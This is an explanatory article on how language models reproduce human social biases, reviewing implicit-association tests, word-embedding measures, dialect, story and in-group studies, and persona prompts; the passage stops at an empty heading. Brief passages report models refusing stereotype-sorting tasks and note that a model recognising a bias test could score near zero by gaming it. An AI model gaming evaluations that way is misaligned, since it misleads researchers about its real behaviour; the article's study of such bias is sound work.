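# How large language models reproduce human social biases, personas and group dynamics, and what this means for society

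## Social bias, personas and group behavior: the ideas the rest depends on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of human writing, which contains social bias, meaning systematic differences in how people are described or treated because of the group they belong to. Psychologists and computer scientists have been testing how much of this bias appears in what models write and decide, and whether it changes when a model plays a character or when many models exchange messages. Many of their experiments adapt older ones on people.

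GPT-4, one of the strongest models of early 2024, is a good example of how hard the results of bias tests are to interpret. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that it overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". They also gave it a standard set of questions that describe two people but leave out the fact needed to choose between them. On the questions about gender, GPT-4 picked "can't answer" 99.8 percent of the time.

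Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 a shuffled list of words, among them home, wedding, office and salary, and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. GPT-4 mostly paired the family words with Julia and the work words with Ben. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no lean and 1 means a perfect split along stereotyped lines, it scored 0.76. In a follow-up task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple about to run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and recommended who should lead which. It tended to give management to Ben. The researchers' automated check for harmful content flagged none of these answers.

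GPT-4's replies to direct questions would suggest that it is not biased against women as managers. In a person, psychologists would treat such replies as evidence about explicit bias, the attitudes someone knowingly holds and can report. The word list is an implicit test, in which researchers infer bias from associations instead of asking for an opinion. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes a human example of implicit bias, in which a physician who sincerely values equality may still withhold a prescription from a Black patient.

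### How a model is made

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. After a vast number of repetitions, the result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

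Suppose that "she" follows the words "the nurse said that" 80% of the time in the training text. The best possible prediction reproduces this bias by giving "she" a probability of 0.8. But a program that always outputs the most likely word amplifies the bias, because it will write "she" every time.

Text is also a skewed sample of the world. *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review, lists some of the imbalances in web text: too much from certain languages, cultures and points of view, and uneven links between groups and traits. The skew can run in an unexpected direction, because writers mention what is unusual and leave out what they take for granted. For example, "male nurse" is a more natural phrase than "female nurse", though most nurses are women. Filtering out slurs and hate sites removes the most visible bias but leaves subtler patterns in place. Developers can't cleanly remove all the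 imbalances because, as the same review points out, a model's command of language depends on a record of which words occur together.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers or pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like these. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* credits this kind of training with effectively suppressing explicit hate speech and overt stereotypes. The training is probably also why GPT-4 rejected the statement about women managers.

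Training a model not to give an answer doesn't necessarily remove the association behind it. Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, describes post-training as a potent way of adding data. On this account, post-training changes the model's responses to the kinds of prompt it covered, but other kinds can bring the old pattern back. Nobody can guarantee that the pattern is suppressed for every prompt. Most people wouldn't want to remove every association anyway. Jessica gives the example of yoga, which women in Western countries probably do more than men. A model that had lost this fact would be less accurate without being fairer.

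Post-training can also introduce bias, because the people who compare answers have their own preferences. Bai and colleagues suspect that training on comparisons may amplify a model's leanings when it has to choose between two candidates, but they offer this only as a hypothesis because companies keep the details of most models private. Post-training can also overcorrect. If raters reliably mark down answers that slight one group but not answers that slight another, training may push the assistant past equal treatment, so that it favors the group the original training text disfavored. So a bias in an assistant does not necessarily come from internet text. To find out which stage produced it, a researcher would want to run the same test on the base model and the assistant.

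Post-training also makes the model respond as one character, the helpful assistant, out of the many voices in its training text. A persona is a character whose traits, views and manner a model's output follows. Users can ask for a different persona with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a given kind of person, such as a retired miner or a first-time voter.

### The experiments on people

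Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes for people to favor their own group. He divided schoolboys into two groups on a trivial pretext, such as which paintings they liked. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, each boy then split points between other boys, never himself, believing the points would become money. The boys favored their own group, sometimes even when a different split would have earned that group more. The summary of Tajfel's Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, concludes that merely dividing people into groups is apparently enough to cause this favoritism. Psychologists call a group based on such an arbitrary label a minimal group, and researchers have since repeated the design with groups of language models.

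Social identity theory grew out of these results. It holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and so want their own group (the in-group) to compare well with others (out-groups). *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) separates this pattern into solidarity with the in-group and hostility toward out-groups. A person can show strong solidarity with their own group and little hostility toward others.

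It is debatable how much the schoolboys' behavior reveals about ordinary life. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents human nature, argues that the design removed everything people normally use to decide how to share, such as merit, need and past dealings, and left them little but the group label. Participants may also have guessed what the experimenter was looking for. These are fair objections to treating the laboratory effect as a measure of everyday prejudice, but in-group favoritism is not limited to one design. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found it in every country studied, though its strength varied widely. Overall, facing an in-group member multiplied the odds of a generous choice by 4.57, and the more generous participants discriminated more.

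The Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words. In a version about gender and careers, people press one key for men's names and work words, and another for women's names and family words. Later the pairings switch. Typical word lists, such as those in *RPAM* (2026), include the names John and Amy and the words "executive" and "home". Someone who sorts faster when John and "executive" share a key shows a stereotype-consistent association, one that matches a common belief about a group.

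Researchers disagree about what the score means. Implicit and explicit measures correlate only weakly, according to Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. Psychologists used to read the score as a hidden personal attitude. A newer view, which Apsel and Jones favor, is that it reflects associations people pick up from their surroundings, whatever they themselves believe. This view fits language models well, since they learn by picking up which words go together.

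Whether the score predicts behavior is also unsettled. In the title of a 2015 paper on the IAT and discrimination, Frederick Oswald and colleagues referred to "small effect sizes of unknown societal significance." Lin and Li write that implicit bias influences behavior more strongly than explicit bias does, but the mixed evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the GPT-4 study, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) agree with a 2019 meta-analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues that the useful question is under what conditions test scores and behavior correlate.

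Solomon Asch studied conformity, in which people change a judgment or action to match what others appear to do. In the early 1950s he seated one real participant among actors and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. When the actors agreed on a plainly wrong line, participants went along in roughly a third of their answers. They did not conform in the other two thirds, which retellings can easily omit. *Manufacturing Pessimism* counts Asch's work, like Tajfel's, among the studies that became classics partly because their morals are simple and memorable.

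Paired audits come from research on discrimination by employers. The auditor submits cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the outcomes. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés that carried randomly assigned names. Résumés with names like Emily and Greg drew about 50 percent more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

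Random assignment makes it clear that the name caused the gap. It is less clear what employers took the name to mean, since a first name can suggest social class or age along with race. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT in the role of hiring manager, therefore has a useful design. One experiment uses the 25 most popular men's and women's names in US census data. The other takes 25 gender-neutral names and makes three copies of each, followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them", which holds everything else about the name fixed. (Pronouns after a name may carry a message of their own, so this isn't a perfect fix either.)

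### Resemblance, process and harm

Discussions of cases like Julia and Ben tend to conflate three claims: that a model's output resembles human output, that the model has the process that produces such output in people, and that the output harms someone. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

Resemblance is the easiest claim to support. It requires giving people and models the same task, with enough rewordings that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. Even then, some results can't be compared. The IAT uses reaction times and its adaptation for models counts word choices, so Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly. The direction of a bias can match across the two tests, but its size has no common unit. Jessica adds that the size of an effect in models depends on what the researcher averages over (prompts, training runs, different models),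 and that without an agreed standard it isn't hard to find a large effect somewhere.

The claim about process needs more evidence. Suppose a model continues "We are" with praise and "They are" with complaints. Social identity theory attributes this pattern in people to a wish to think well of oneself. A model might produce the same sentences simply because people who had that wish wrote much of its training text. Collecting more sentences of this kind can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict them. Examining the model's internal computations might, and so might testing an intervention with a known effect on people, provided the two explanations predict different effects on the model.

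Apsel and Jones suggest one such intervention, which is to make the model reason step by step. People get worse at recognizing a hidden pattern in strings of letters when they have to put their reasoning into words. If a model's associations depended on the same kind of automatic process, step-by-step reasoning should disturb them too, including associations between words that have nothing to do with social groups. The GPT-4 study makes no such claim. Bai and colleagues say that they have no account of the mechanism, and that an indirect test doesn't establish anything about conscious or unconscious states in a model or a person.

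Showing harm requires evidence from outside the test that someone used a model for the task, acted on its answer, and left a person worse off than under the realistic alternative, which is usually a human decision with its own biases. Jessica proposes starting with tasks that are likely to be common, such as summarizing and ranking résumés. The workshop question is weak evidence of harm because no real person lost a workshop, and Bai and colleagues concede that the question closely mirrors the word list, which may limit how well it represents real decisions. Some harms involve no single decision, as when many slightly skewed descriptions change how the public sees a group, and these are even harder to measure.

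A model's bias can do harm without resembling a human one. A model that marked applicants down for a reason no human recruiter has would hurt them just as much. A stereotyped association may also be harmless or even useful. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model without any, since it might be unable to recognize stereotypes.

Several steps separate a biased sentence on the web from a person who is disadvantaged by it. A model learns from text, and a prompt or further training gives it a persona. Copies of the model may work together as agents, meaning models that take a series of actions, and influence one another's output. A user then follows or ignores the model's advice, and an institution such as a hospital or an employer turns many of these choices into routine. A bias can grow, fade or change direction at any of these steps, so measuring it at one step gives weak evidence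 about the next.

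## How stereotypes enter a model and survive its training

The first language programs in which researchers measured stereotypes were much simpler than today's models. They stored each word as a word vector, a list of numbers that gives the word a position in space. Training moves words that occur in similar contexts closer together, so "doctor" ends up nearer to "nurse" than to "gravel", although nobody tells the program what any of these words mean. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a version in which this space has 300 dimensions.

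Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which appeared in Science in 2017, looked in these vectors for the associations that the IAT finds in people. Their measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses closeness in space where the IAT uses reaction time. For a word *w* and two sets of words *A* and *B*, it computes

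*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Let *A* be career words and *B* family words. In an invented example, "John" has an average cosine of 0.28 with the career words and 0.21 with the family words, so his score is the difference, 0.07. "Amy" has averages of 0.20 and 0.30, so her score is −0.10. The test averages the scores for a set of men's names and subtracts the average for a set of women's names. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of all the names' scores gives an effect size. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers reshuffle the names between the two sets many times and count how often a random split produces a gap as large.

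Caliskan and colleagues tested ten associations using word lists from earlier studies of people, most of which had used the IAT, and found all ten in the vectors. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, and flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were. The program learned these associations from web text alone, so they can arise without an upbringing or loyalty to a group. However, the direction of a WEAT result is more trustworthy than its size. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

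### A stereotype with a known right answer

A WEAT score also can't separate a stereotype from a fact. Career words might lie close to men's names partly because more executives have been men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) avoided this problem in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* by studying age. According to US census data, men and women in the workforce do not differ systematically in age, so a consistent age gap between male and female workers in media is a distortion.

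The researchers found an age gap between women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos. In Google results for searches such as "doctor" or "banker", human coders judged the women to be younger than the men. The coders could have been applying a stereotype, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose ages are public. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. This rules out misjudged ages, but film studios may hire younger women, in which case IMDb would accurately reflect a skewed industry. The comparison with the census is better evidence that the internet itself distorts age. In the sales, production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google Images showed them as younger.

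Guilbeault and colleagues then turned to text, using GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They measured where thousands of social categories, such as "intern" and "cook", fell in the model on a scale from female to male and another from young to old. The two positions correlated at 0.87, so categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end. GPT-2 is a base model, with no post-training, so the pattern comes from its training text.

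ChatGPT still showed the age gap after post-training. The researchers had it write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under men's and women's names. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), it made the women 1.6 years younger on average, and when it later graded the résumés, it rated those of older men higher. The 1.6 years can't be compared directly with the 6.5 years on IMDb, since actors are not typical workers. But in both cases the women are younger than the men, and the workforce has no such age gap.

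A filter for offensive language would not flag a résumé for giving a graduation date that is a year and a half too late. According to Stanford's (2025) summary of the research, the team criticizes AI companies for relying too heavily on such simple filters.

### Direct questions and word lists

GPT-4 rejected sexist statements but still assigned office words to Ben and wedding words to Julia. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes another example, from an experiment by Yachao Zhao and colleagues. GPT-3.5 filled in blanks to produce statements like "women are nurses as men are surgeons", then tended to label those same statements as wrong. Post-training had apparently changed how the model judged such statements without changing which ones it was likely to write.

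Bai and colleagues designed their word association test for models whose vectors companies keep private. They took the names and words from existing IATs, with equal numbers of words from the two categories, such as career and home. After the model has written a name next to every word, the researcher calculates the share of words in each category that got the stereotypical name, adds the two shares and subtracts 1. If the model gives 7 of 8 career words to Ben and 6 of 8 home words to Julia, the score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625.

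Using both categories keeps a simple preference for one name from looking like a stereotype. A model that wrote "Ben" after every word would score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. (The equation printed in the paper divides by the number of times the model used each name, which would make the first example 0.635. The paper's worked examples divide by the number of words in each category, and so do Apsel and Jones.)

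In one run on school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five of seven sciences to "boy" and five of seven humanities to "girl", for a score of 0.43. In another run, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for the maximum score of 1. Across eight models and 21 stereotypes, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on all but two, which concerned names of Asian and Hispanic origin. On sexual orientation, the bias was reversed, and the models assigned the more positive words to gay people. Larger models tended to have higher scores. Bai and colleagues suspect that post-training erased some associations from the small models that the large ones kept.

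The perfect score on race probably overstates the bias against Black people, because "white" and "black" are also colors that English has long associated with good and evil. The models showed less bias when the test used African names instead. Apsel and Jones make the same point about a test that uses "light" and "dark" for skin tone.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the scores predict decisions by having GPT-4 do a word list and then make a related decision, such as who should lead which workshop. A one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalized group by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks within a single prompt, so it made the decision with its own word list in the preceding text, which may explain some of the link.

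The form of the question also mattered. GPT-4 was much less biased when Bai and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It recommended science to female students 91 percent of the time and the humanities 100 percent of the time. The association is real, but users are most likely to encounter it when a task forces a choice between two people. Even then, it does not necessarily decide the outcome, and some audits of hiring decisions find that models lean toward women.

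### Dialect

A person's way of writing can signal their group without any name or label. In a 2024 study in Nature, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. The models linked writers of African American English to words like "lazy" and "dirty". They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in invented court cases. When asked openly about Black people, the later models in the study gave much more favorable adjectives. Training on human feedback had improved these open answers but left the reaction to dialect largely unchanged.

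The newest model in that study was GPT-4, which developers have replaced several times since. The finding is good evidence that post-training at the time missed one way race enters a text, but it is weak evidence about the models people use now.

Dialect tests can also measure associations that are not necessarily prejudice. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) compares people and models on a Dutch street dialect. In its IAT for people, participants sort Straattaal and Standard Dutch words together with names that suggest a migration background or the lack of one. A positive score means that someone links Straattaal with people who have a migration background, which could simply reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks it. Prejudice also involves thinking worse of people because of how they speak, and Hofmann's adjectives and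 verdicts come closer to measuring that.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Many recent models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lee and Lai, whose study later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence, considered the length of this reasoning a closer parallel to the IAT's reaction times, because a model might write more when a pairing goes against a stereotype.

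Each of Lee and Lai's prompts listed the words for two groups and two categories, stated a rule for pairing them, and asked the model to sort a single word, such as "Steve". In the stereotype-consistent condition, for example, the rule was to put men with career and women with family. The other condition reversed the rule. They ran ten tests with twenty phrasings of the request, giving each of five models 12,920 prompts, and counted the reasoning tokens. The table gives the averages for one social test and one test unrelated to people.

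| Model | Career and family: with the stereotype | Career and family: against it | Flowers and insects: usual pairing | Flowers and insects: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70 | 99 | 64 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 177 | 209 | 196 | 259 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 108 | 106 | 194 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 175 | 181 | 238 | 441 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 280 | 213 | 232 | 253 |

Four of the models used more tokens on most of the pairings that went against a stereotype. The average increase for o3-mini was 53 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens on the stereotypical pairings in every race and gender test, though it followed the usual pattern in the tests on flowers, weapons and age.

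The table doesn't support reading these counts as amounts of bias, or concluding that Claude alone is biased in the opposite direction.

A token count measures computation, because the model runs once for every token it writes, but it is harder to establish what that computation is for. In all four models that followed the usual pattern, the gap in tokens was larger for flowers and insects than for career and family. Qwen-3 8B used 3 percent more tokens to go against the gender stereotype about career and family, and 85 percent more to call insects pleasant. So the gap appears whenever a rule clashes with a familiar association, whether or not that association is a social stereotype.

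Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, propose a mechanism that would produce this. They find that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it receives a question, and tends to reason at excessive length when later steps conflict with that guess. If the guess comes from a stereotype, the model would use extra tokens when its later reasoning contradicts the stereotype. On this account, Lee and Lai detected a learned association but not unfair treatment, because the prompt dictated the answer and left the model no decision to make about anyone.

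Caution can also add tokens. In the largest race test, o3-mini averaged 330 tokens when the rule agreed with the stereotype and 522 when it went against it. Both averages were several times what it used for flowers and insects. OpenAI doesn't reveal o3-mini's reasoning text, but much of it may have been about whether to do the task. The refusals fit this explanation, because on race each model wrote more in the condition it refused more often. About 85 percent of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, while about 84 percent of Claude's came when the rule agreed with it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis, but that doesn't remove the replies in which a model reasoned about whether to refuse and then complied.

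Refusals can't explain everything, because Claude also showed the reverse pattern on gender, where it almost never refused. Its recognition of the test can't explain everything either, because the term "IAT", which came up 1,672 times in its reasoning, appeared mostly in the condition where it wrote less. Lee and Lai think safety training probably caused the reversal, but they leave open how. Closer study of the reasoning text might not settle that question. The computer scientist William Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a model's written reasoning is meaningful.

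The counts are therefore reasonable evidence that a model has learned an association, especially when its reasoning shows no sign of caution, but they are a poor way to rank models by bias.

### Reasoning as a remedy

If models write more when they go against a stereotype, reasoning might help them avoid stereotypes. In February 2026, Apsel and Jones ran the word association test with and without reasoning on the 15 stereotypes that gave the most consistent results in the earlier study. They repeated each test 50 times per model and condition.

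| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The scores fell by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude but hardly changed for the other two families. Averaged over all four, the association between Black people and guilt fell from 0.99 to 0.56, and the association between men and careers fell from 0.83 to 0.35. The association between mental illness and danger nearly vanished, falling from 0.37 to 0.05, and so did the negative association with Islam, which fell from 0.34 to 0.04.

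Five of the fifteen stereotypes showed no significant change. Four (English learners, Judaism, weight and eating habits) started with scores fairly close to zero, so there was little to remove. The fifth was skin tone, which stayed at 0.99, perhaps because "light" and "dark" have many meanings unrelated to people.

The average score for age fell, but only because Gemini's dropped from 0.87 to 0.10. In the GPT family it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. Claude sometimes showed the opposite bias to the one the test was designed to detect. With reasoning on, it tended to give words like "command" to women and "submissive" to men, and its score for weight went from −0.13 to −0.72, which means it mostly gave the pleasant words to "fat".

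In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning disrupts learned associations in general, using neutral verbs that usually appear with good or bad things, such as "restore" with peace and "cause" with damage. The models tended to pair verbs like "restore" with pleasant words and verbs like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model family, which counts against the general explanation. More likely, reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply what it learned about social groups in post-training, which would not have covered words like "restore".

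The table does not isolate the effect of reasoning equally well for every model family. Claude and Gemini have a setting that turns reasoning on and off, but GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models that may differ in other relevant ways. Llama's result is very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Its prompt included the phrase "let's think step by step" followed by an instruction to write nothing except the word pairs, so the model may have done no reasoning. That would explain why its scores were almost identical in the two conditions.

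*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, however, tested ten models and found no significant reduction in bias from step-by-step reasoning. The average score for race was 0.61. Apsel and Jones also cite studies in which reasoning made bias worse on more direct tests. They concede that a reasoning model may have learned to do well on this particular task while remaining biased elsewhere. A model that recognizes a stereotype test can score near zero by assigning the names evenly. So far, reasoning looks like a partial remedy that works in some models, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to ordinary use.

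### Stories in ten languages

Stories are a useful check for stereotypes, because a model writing one has no list of words to balance. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model invented the rest. Three other language models then extracted the character's age, job, education and other attributes from the story.

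The researchers looked for attributes that appeared together unusually often. They measured this with lift, which is the share of characters with attribute *a* who also have attribute *b*, divided by the share of all characters who have *b*. If 4 percent of all characters worked in finance but 10 percent of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. They kept the 1,580 statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2 and asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

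Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 linked Jewish characters with financial professions, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Some of the models scored almost perfectly on the standard multiple-choice test of bias, including Claude Opus 4.6 with 99.7 percent. The totals count associations rather than stories, so they don't show how often a reader would meet a stereotype. The pattern appears only across many stories, since a single story about a Jewish banker is unremarkable.

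The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models pick up the stereotypes in each language's training text. Alternatively, a prompt in Hindi may lead a model to set the story in India and apply ideas about India that it learned from English. Either way, a test in English alone would miss many of these associations. The British panel probably missed some too, since raters may not recognize a stereotype from a culture they don't know.

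When the same models rated the associations for harm, they were slightly stricter than the panel about gender and more lenient about education, income, religion and age. Fairness research and post-training have also concentrated on gender. Education, employment and income were among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories, so a model that checks its own writing is likely to be least reliable where harmful associations are most common. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes somewhat reduced the number of harmful associations, while encouraging them to write diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

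## How models favor an in-group in what they write and choose

Unlike a stereotype, which ties a trait to a particular group, in-group favoritism needs only a distinction between "us" and "them". Hu and colleagues tested for it by having 77 models write sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". Neither opening names a group, so a consistent difference in tone must come from the pronoun and whatever usually follows it.

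The researchers collected 2,000 usable sentences from each model, half with each opening. For 56 of the models, the two opening words were a sufficient prompt. Most assistants need a longer one, so the researchers showed them a random sentence from the web and asked for a new one with the required opening. A separate program then classed every sentence as positive, neutral or negative. For example, GPT-2 Large continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people", which the program classed as positive.

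Hu and colleagues report the results as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Across the 56 models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are". If half of the "They are" sentences were positive, which is odds of 1 to 1, the odds for "We are" would be 1.93 to 1, so 1.93/2.93, or about 66 percent, of those sentences would be positive. If only 10 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 18 percent of the "We are" sentences would be.

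| Who wrote the sentences | Increase in odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Increase in odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| People, in web text used for training | 68% | 70% |
| 56 models given only the two words | 93% | 115% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 86% | 83% |
| The same models after training on partisan posts | 361% | 550% |
| Models in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
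| Users in real conversations | 86% | 158% |

Of the 56 models, all but four showed significant solidarity with the in-group, and all but six showed significant hostility toward the out-group. Larger models were no less biased, and were very slightly more hostile toward the out-group.

On average, the models showed slightly more in-group bias than the human text. Individually, 44 models did not differ significantly from the human average on solidarity, and 42 did not on hostility. Some of these models may still differ moderately from the human average, because a sample of 2,000 sentences can miss a difference of that size.

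The labels "solidarity" and "hostility" also overstate what the classifier detects. Companies and clubs write "We are" on their websites to advertise themselves, so a model could learn to follow those words with a cheerful tone without learning to favor anyone. A sentence like "They are starving" is negative but may well express sympathy. Hu and colleagues describe their test as a simplified view of a complex phenomenon. The test is good evidence only that models reproduce the slant of human writing about "us" and "them".

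### What the training text contributes

To test whether training text causes these biases, Hu and colleagues took models from three families and trained them further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Both biases rose sharply, with hostility toward the out-group rising more than solidarity with the in-group. At the new odds, if half of the "We are" sentences were negative, about 87 percent of the "They are" sentences would be. A small GPT-2 model trained on the Republican posts wrote about "the evil Democrats who have failed America". Because the researchers compared the same models before and after this training, their results are much stronger evidence about the cause than the resemblance between models and web text.

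The researchers then filtered the posts and retrained the smallest GPT-2 on what was left. In different versions, they removed positive sentences about "we", negative sentences about "they", or both. Removing half of these sentences made little difference. Removing all of both kinds reduced the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower, and solidarity almost disappeared.

This is encouraging, but the filter removed almost exactly the kind of sentence that the test counts. Removing only half of these sentences had a weak effect, which suggests that a filter would have to be very thorough. Hu and colleagues did not train a model from scratch on filtered text, which would have cost far too much. They also worry that a collection of political posts without any pride or anger would misrepresent what people think.

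Post-training also helped. Models trained to follow instructions showed less hostility than their base versions, but no less solidarity. Models that also learned from people's preferences between answers tended to score lower on both. This comparison is less reliable because the preference-trained models received the longer prompt, which included a sentence from the web. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, changing only the prompt made Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct less biased and Google's text-bison more biased.

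### Real conversations

People don't usually ask chatbots to complete sentences, so Hu and colleagues also searched two public collections of conversations, WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which covers 25 models. In about 25,000 sentences with the two openings, the models showed the same bias as before, and users were more negative about "them" than the models were.

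An earlier version of the study by Hu and colleagues reports results for WildChat and LMSYS separately. Users were more negative toward the out-group than the models in both collections. The odds of a negative sentence rose by 120 percent for users and 40 percent for models on WildChat, and by 208 and 78 percent on LMSYS. Users showed more in-group solidarity than the models on WildChat but less on LMSYS. In these data, then, people were consistently more biased than chatbots only in their negativity toward the out-group.

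These figures don't show that a chatbot took its user's side. A model may write "They are" in a short story or complaint letter that the user asked for, and the count includes those sentences too. Users' own negativity may also make the replies more negative, a possibility that Hu and colleagues raised but did not test.

### Chinese models

*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in Mandarin with ten models, five of them base models. All ten were biased toward "we" and against "they". In the base models, the bias came more from negativity about the out-group than from praise of the in-group. Most of the post-trained models showed the two about equally, with odds around 40 percent higher for models such as DeepSeek-V3. Like the English results, this suggests that post-training suppresses hostility more than self-praise.

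Written Chinese has separate words for a male or mixed "they" and a female "they". The base models had 10 to 30 percent higher odds of producing a negative sentence with the female form. Four of the five post-trained models showed no significant difference. The fifth, Qwen3-8B, had odds about 50 percent higher, but only 15 to 23 percent of its sentences passed the quality filter, so its result is less reliable than the others.

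Liu and colleagues also tested 240 social groups on a single model from the Qwen3-8B family, using the openings "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". The usual pattern was strongest for groups defined by gender, education and nationality. It reversed for ethnicity, which the researchers tentatively attribute to safety training. These results are hard to interpret because "they" in "As doctoral graduates, they are" most naturally refers to the graduates. The test may therefore compare speaking as a group with speaking about that same group, rather than about a rival one.

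In Chinese conversations from WildChat, the assistants showed strong solidarity and hostility, while users showed no significant solidarity and only weak hostility. The pattern in English was the opposite. However, users wrote just 493 of the 4,079 Chinese sentences, too few to rule out a moderate bias among users. The assistants were versions of ChatGPT, mostly GPT-3.5, so the result doesn't describe Chinese models.

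### Giving "we" a political identity

A persona prompt can specify a model's in-group. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, reported that assigning a model an identity leads it to separate "we" from "they". Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, to consider themselves conservative or liberal in US politics. GPT-4.1 then rated each resulting sentence from 0 to 100 for favoritism or hostility.

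Both the conservative and the liberal persona raised overall bias above the level the models showed without a persona. The conservative persona was more hostile toward the out-group in every model. It scored 87.2 to the liberal persona's 68.6 in GPT-4.1, but the gap was smaller in Llama 3.1, at 94.7 to 91.4. The liberal persona generally showed at least as much solidarity as the conservative one. Naming the opposing party as the target raised hostility by an average of 9.1 percent for liberal personas and 7.7 percent for conservative ones.

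The scoring makes the comparison between parties less certain. GPT-4.1's ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 12.6 points, which is more than the gap between the parties in several models. Averaging over many sentences cancels random errors, but it would not correct any tendency by GPT-4.1 to rate conservative language as more hostile. The sentences also show how a model portrays conservatives and liberals, and both portrayals may be caricatures.

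The change from no persona to a political one is easier to trust because it also appears in the vocabulary. Without a persona, the words most closely associated with "they" included "lovely" and "gorgeous". With either political persona they included "hypocritical". (It is odd, then, that the models' average hostility scores without a persona were already between 45 and 64. Scores on this scale are probably more useful for comparing conditions than as absolute amounts of hostility.)

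### Two biases or one

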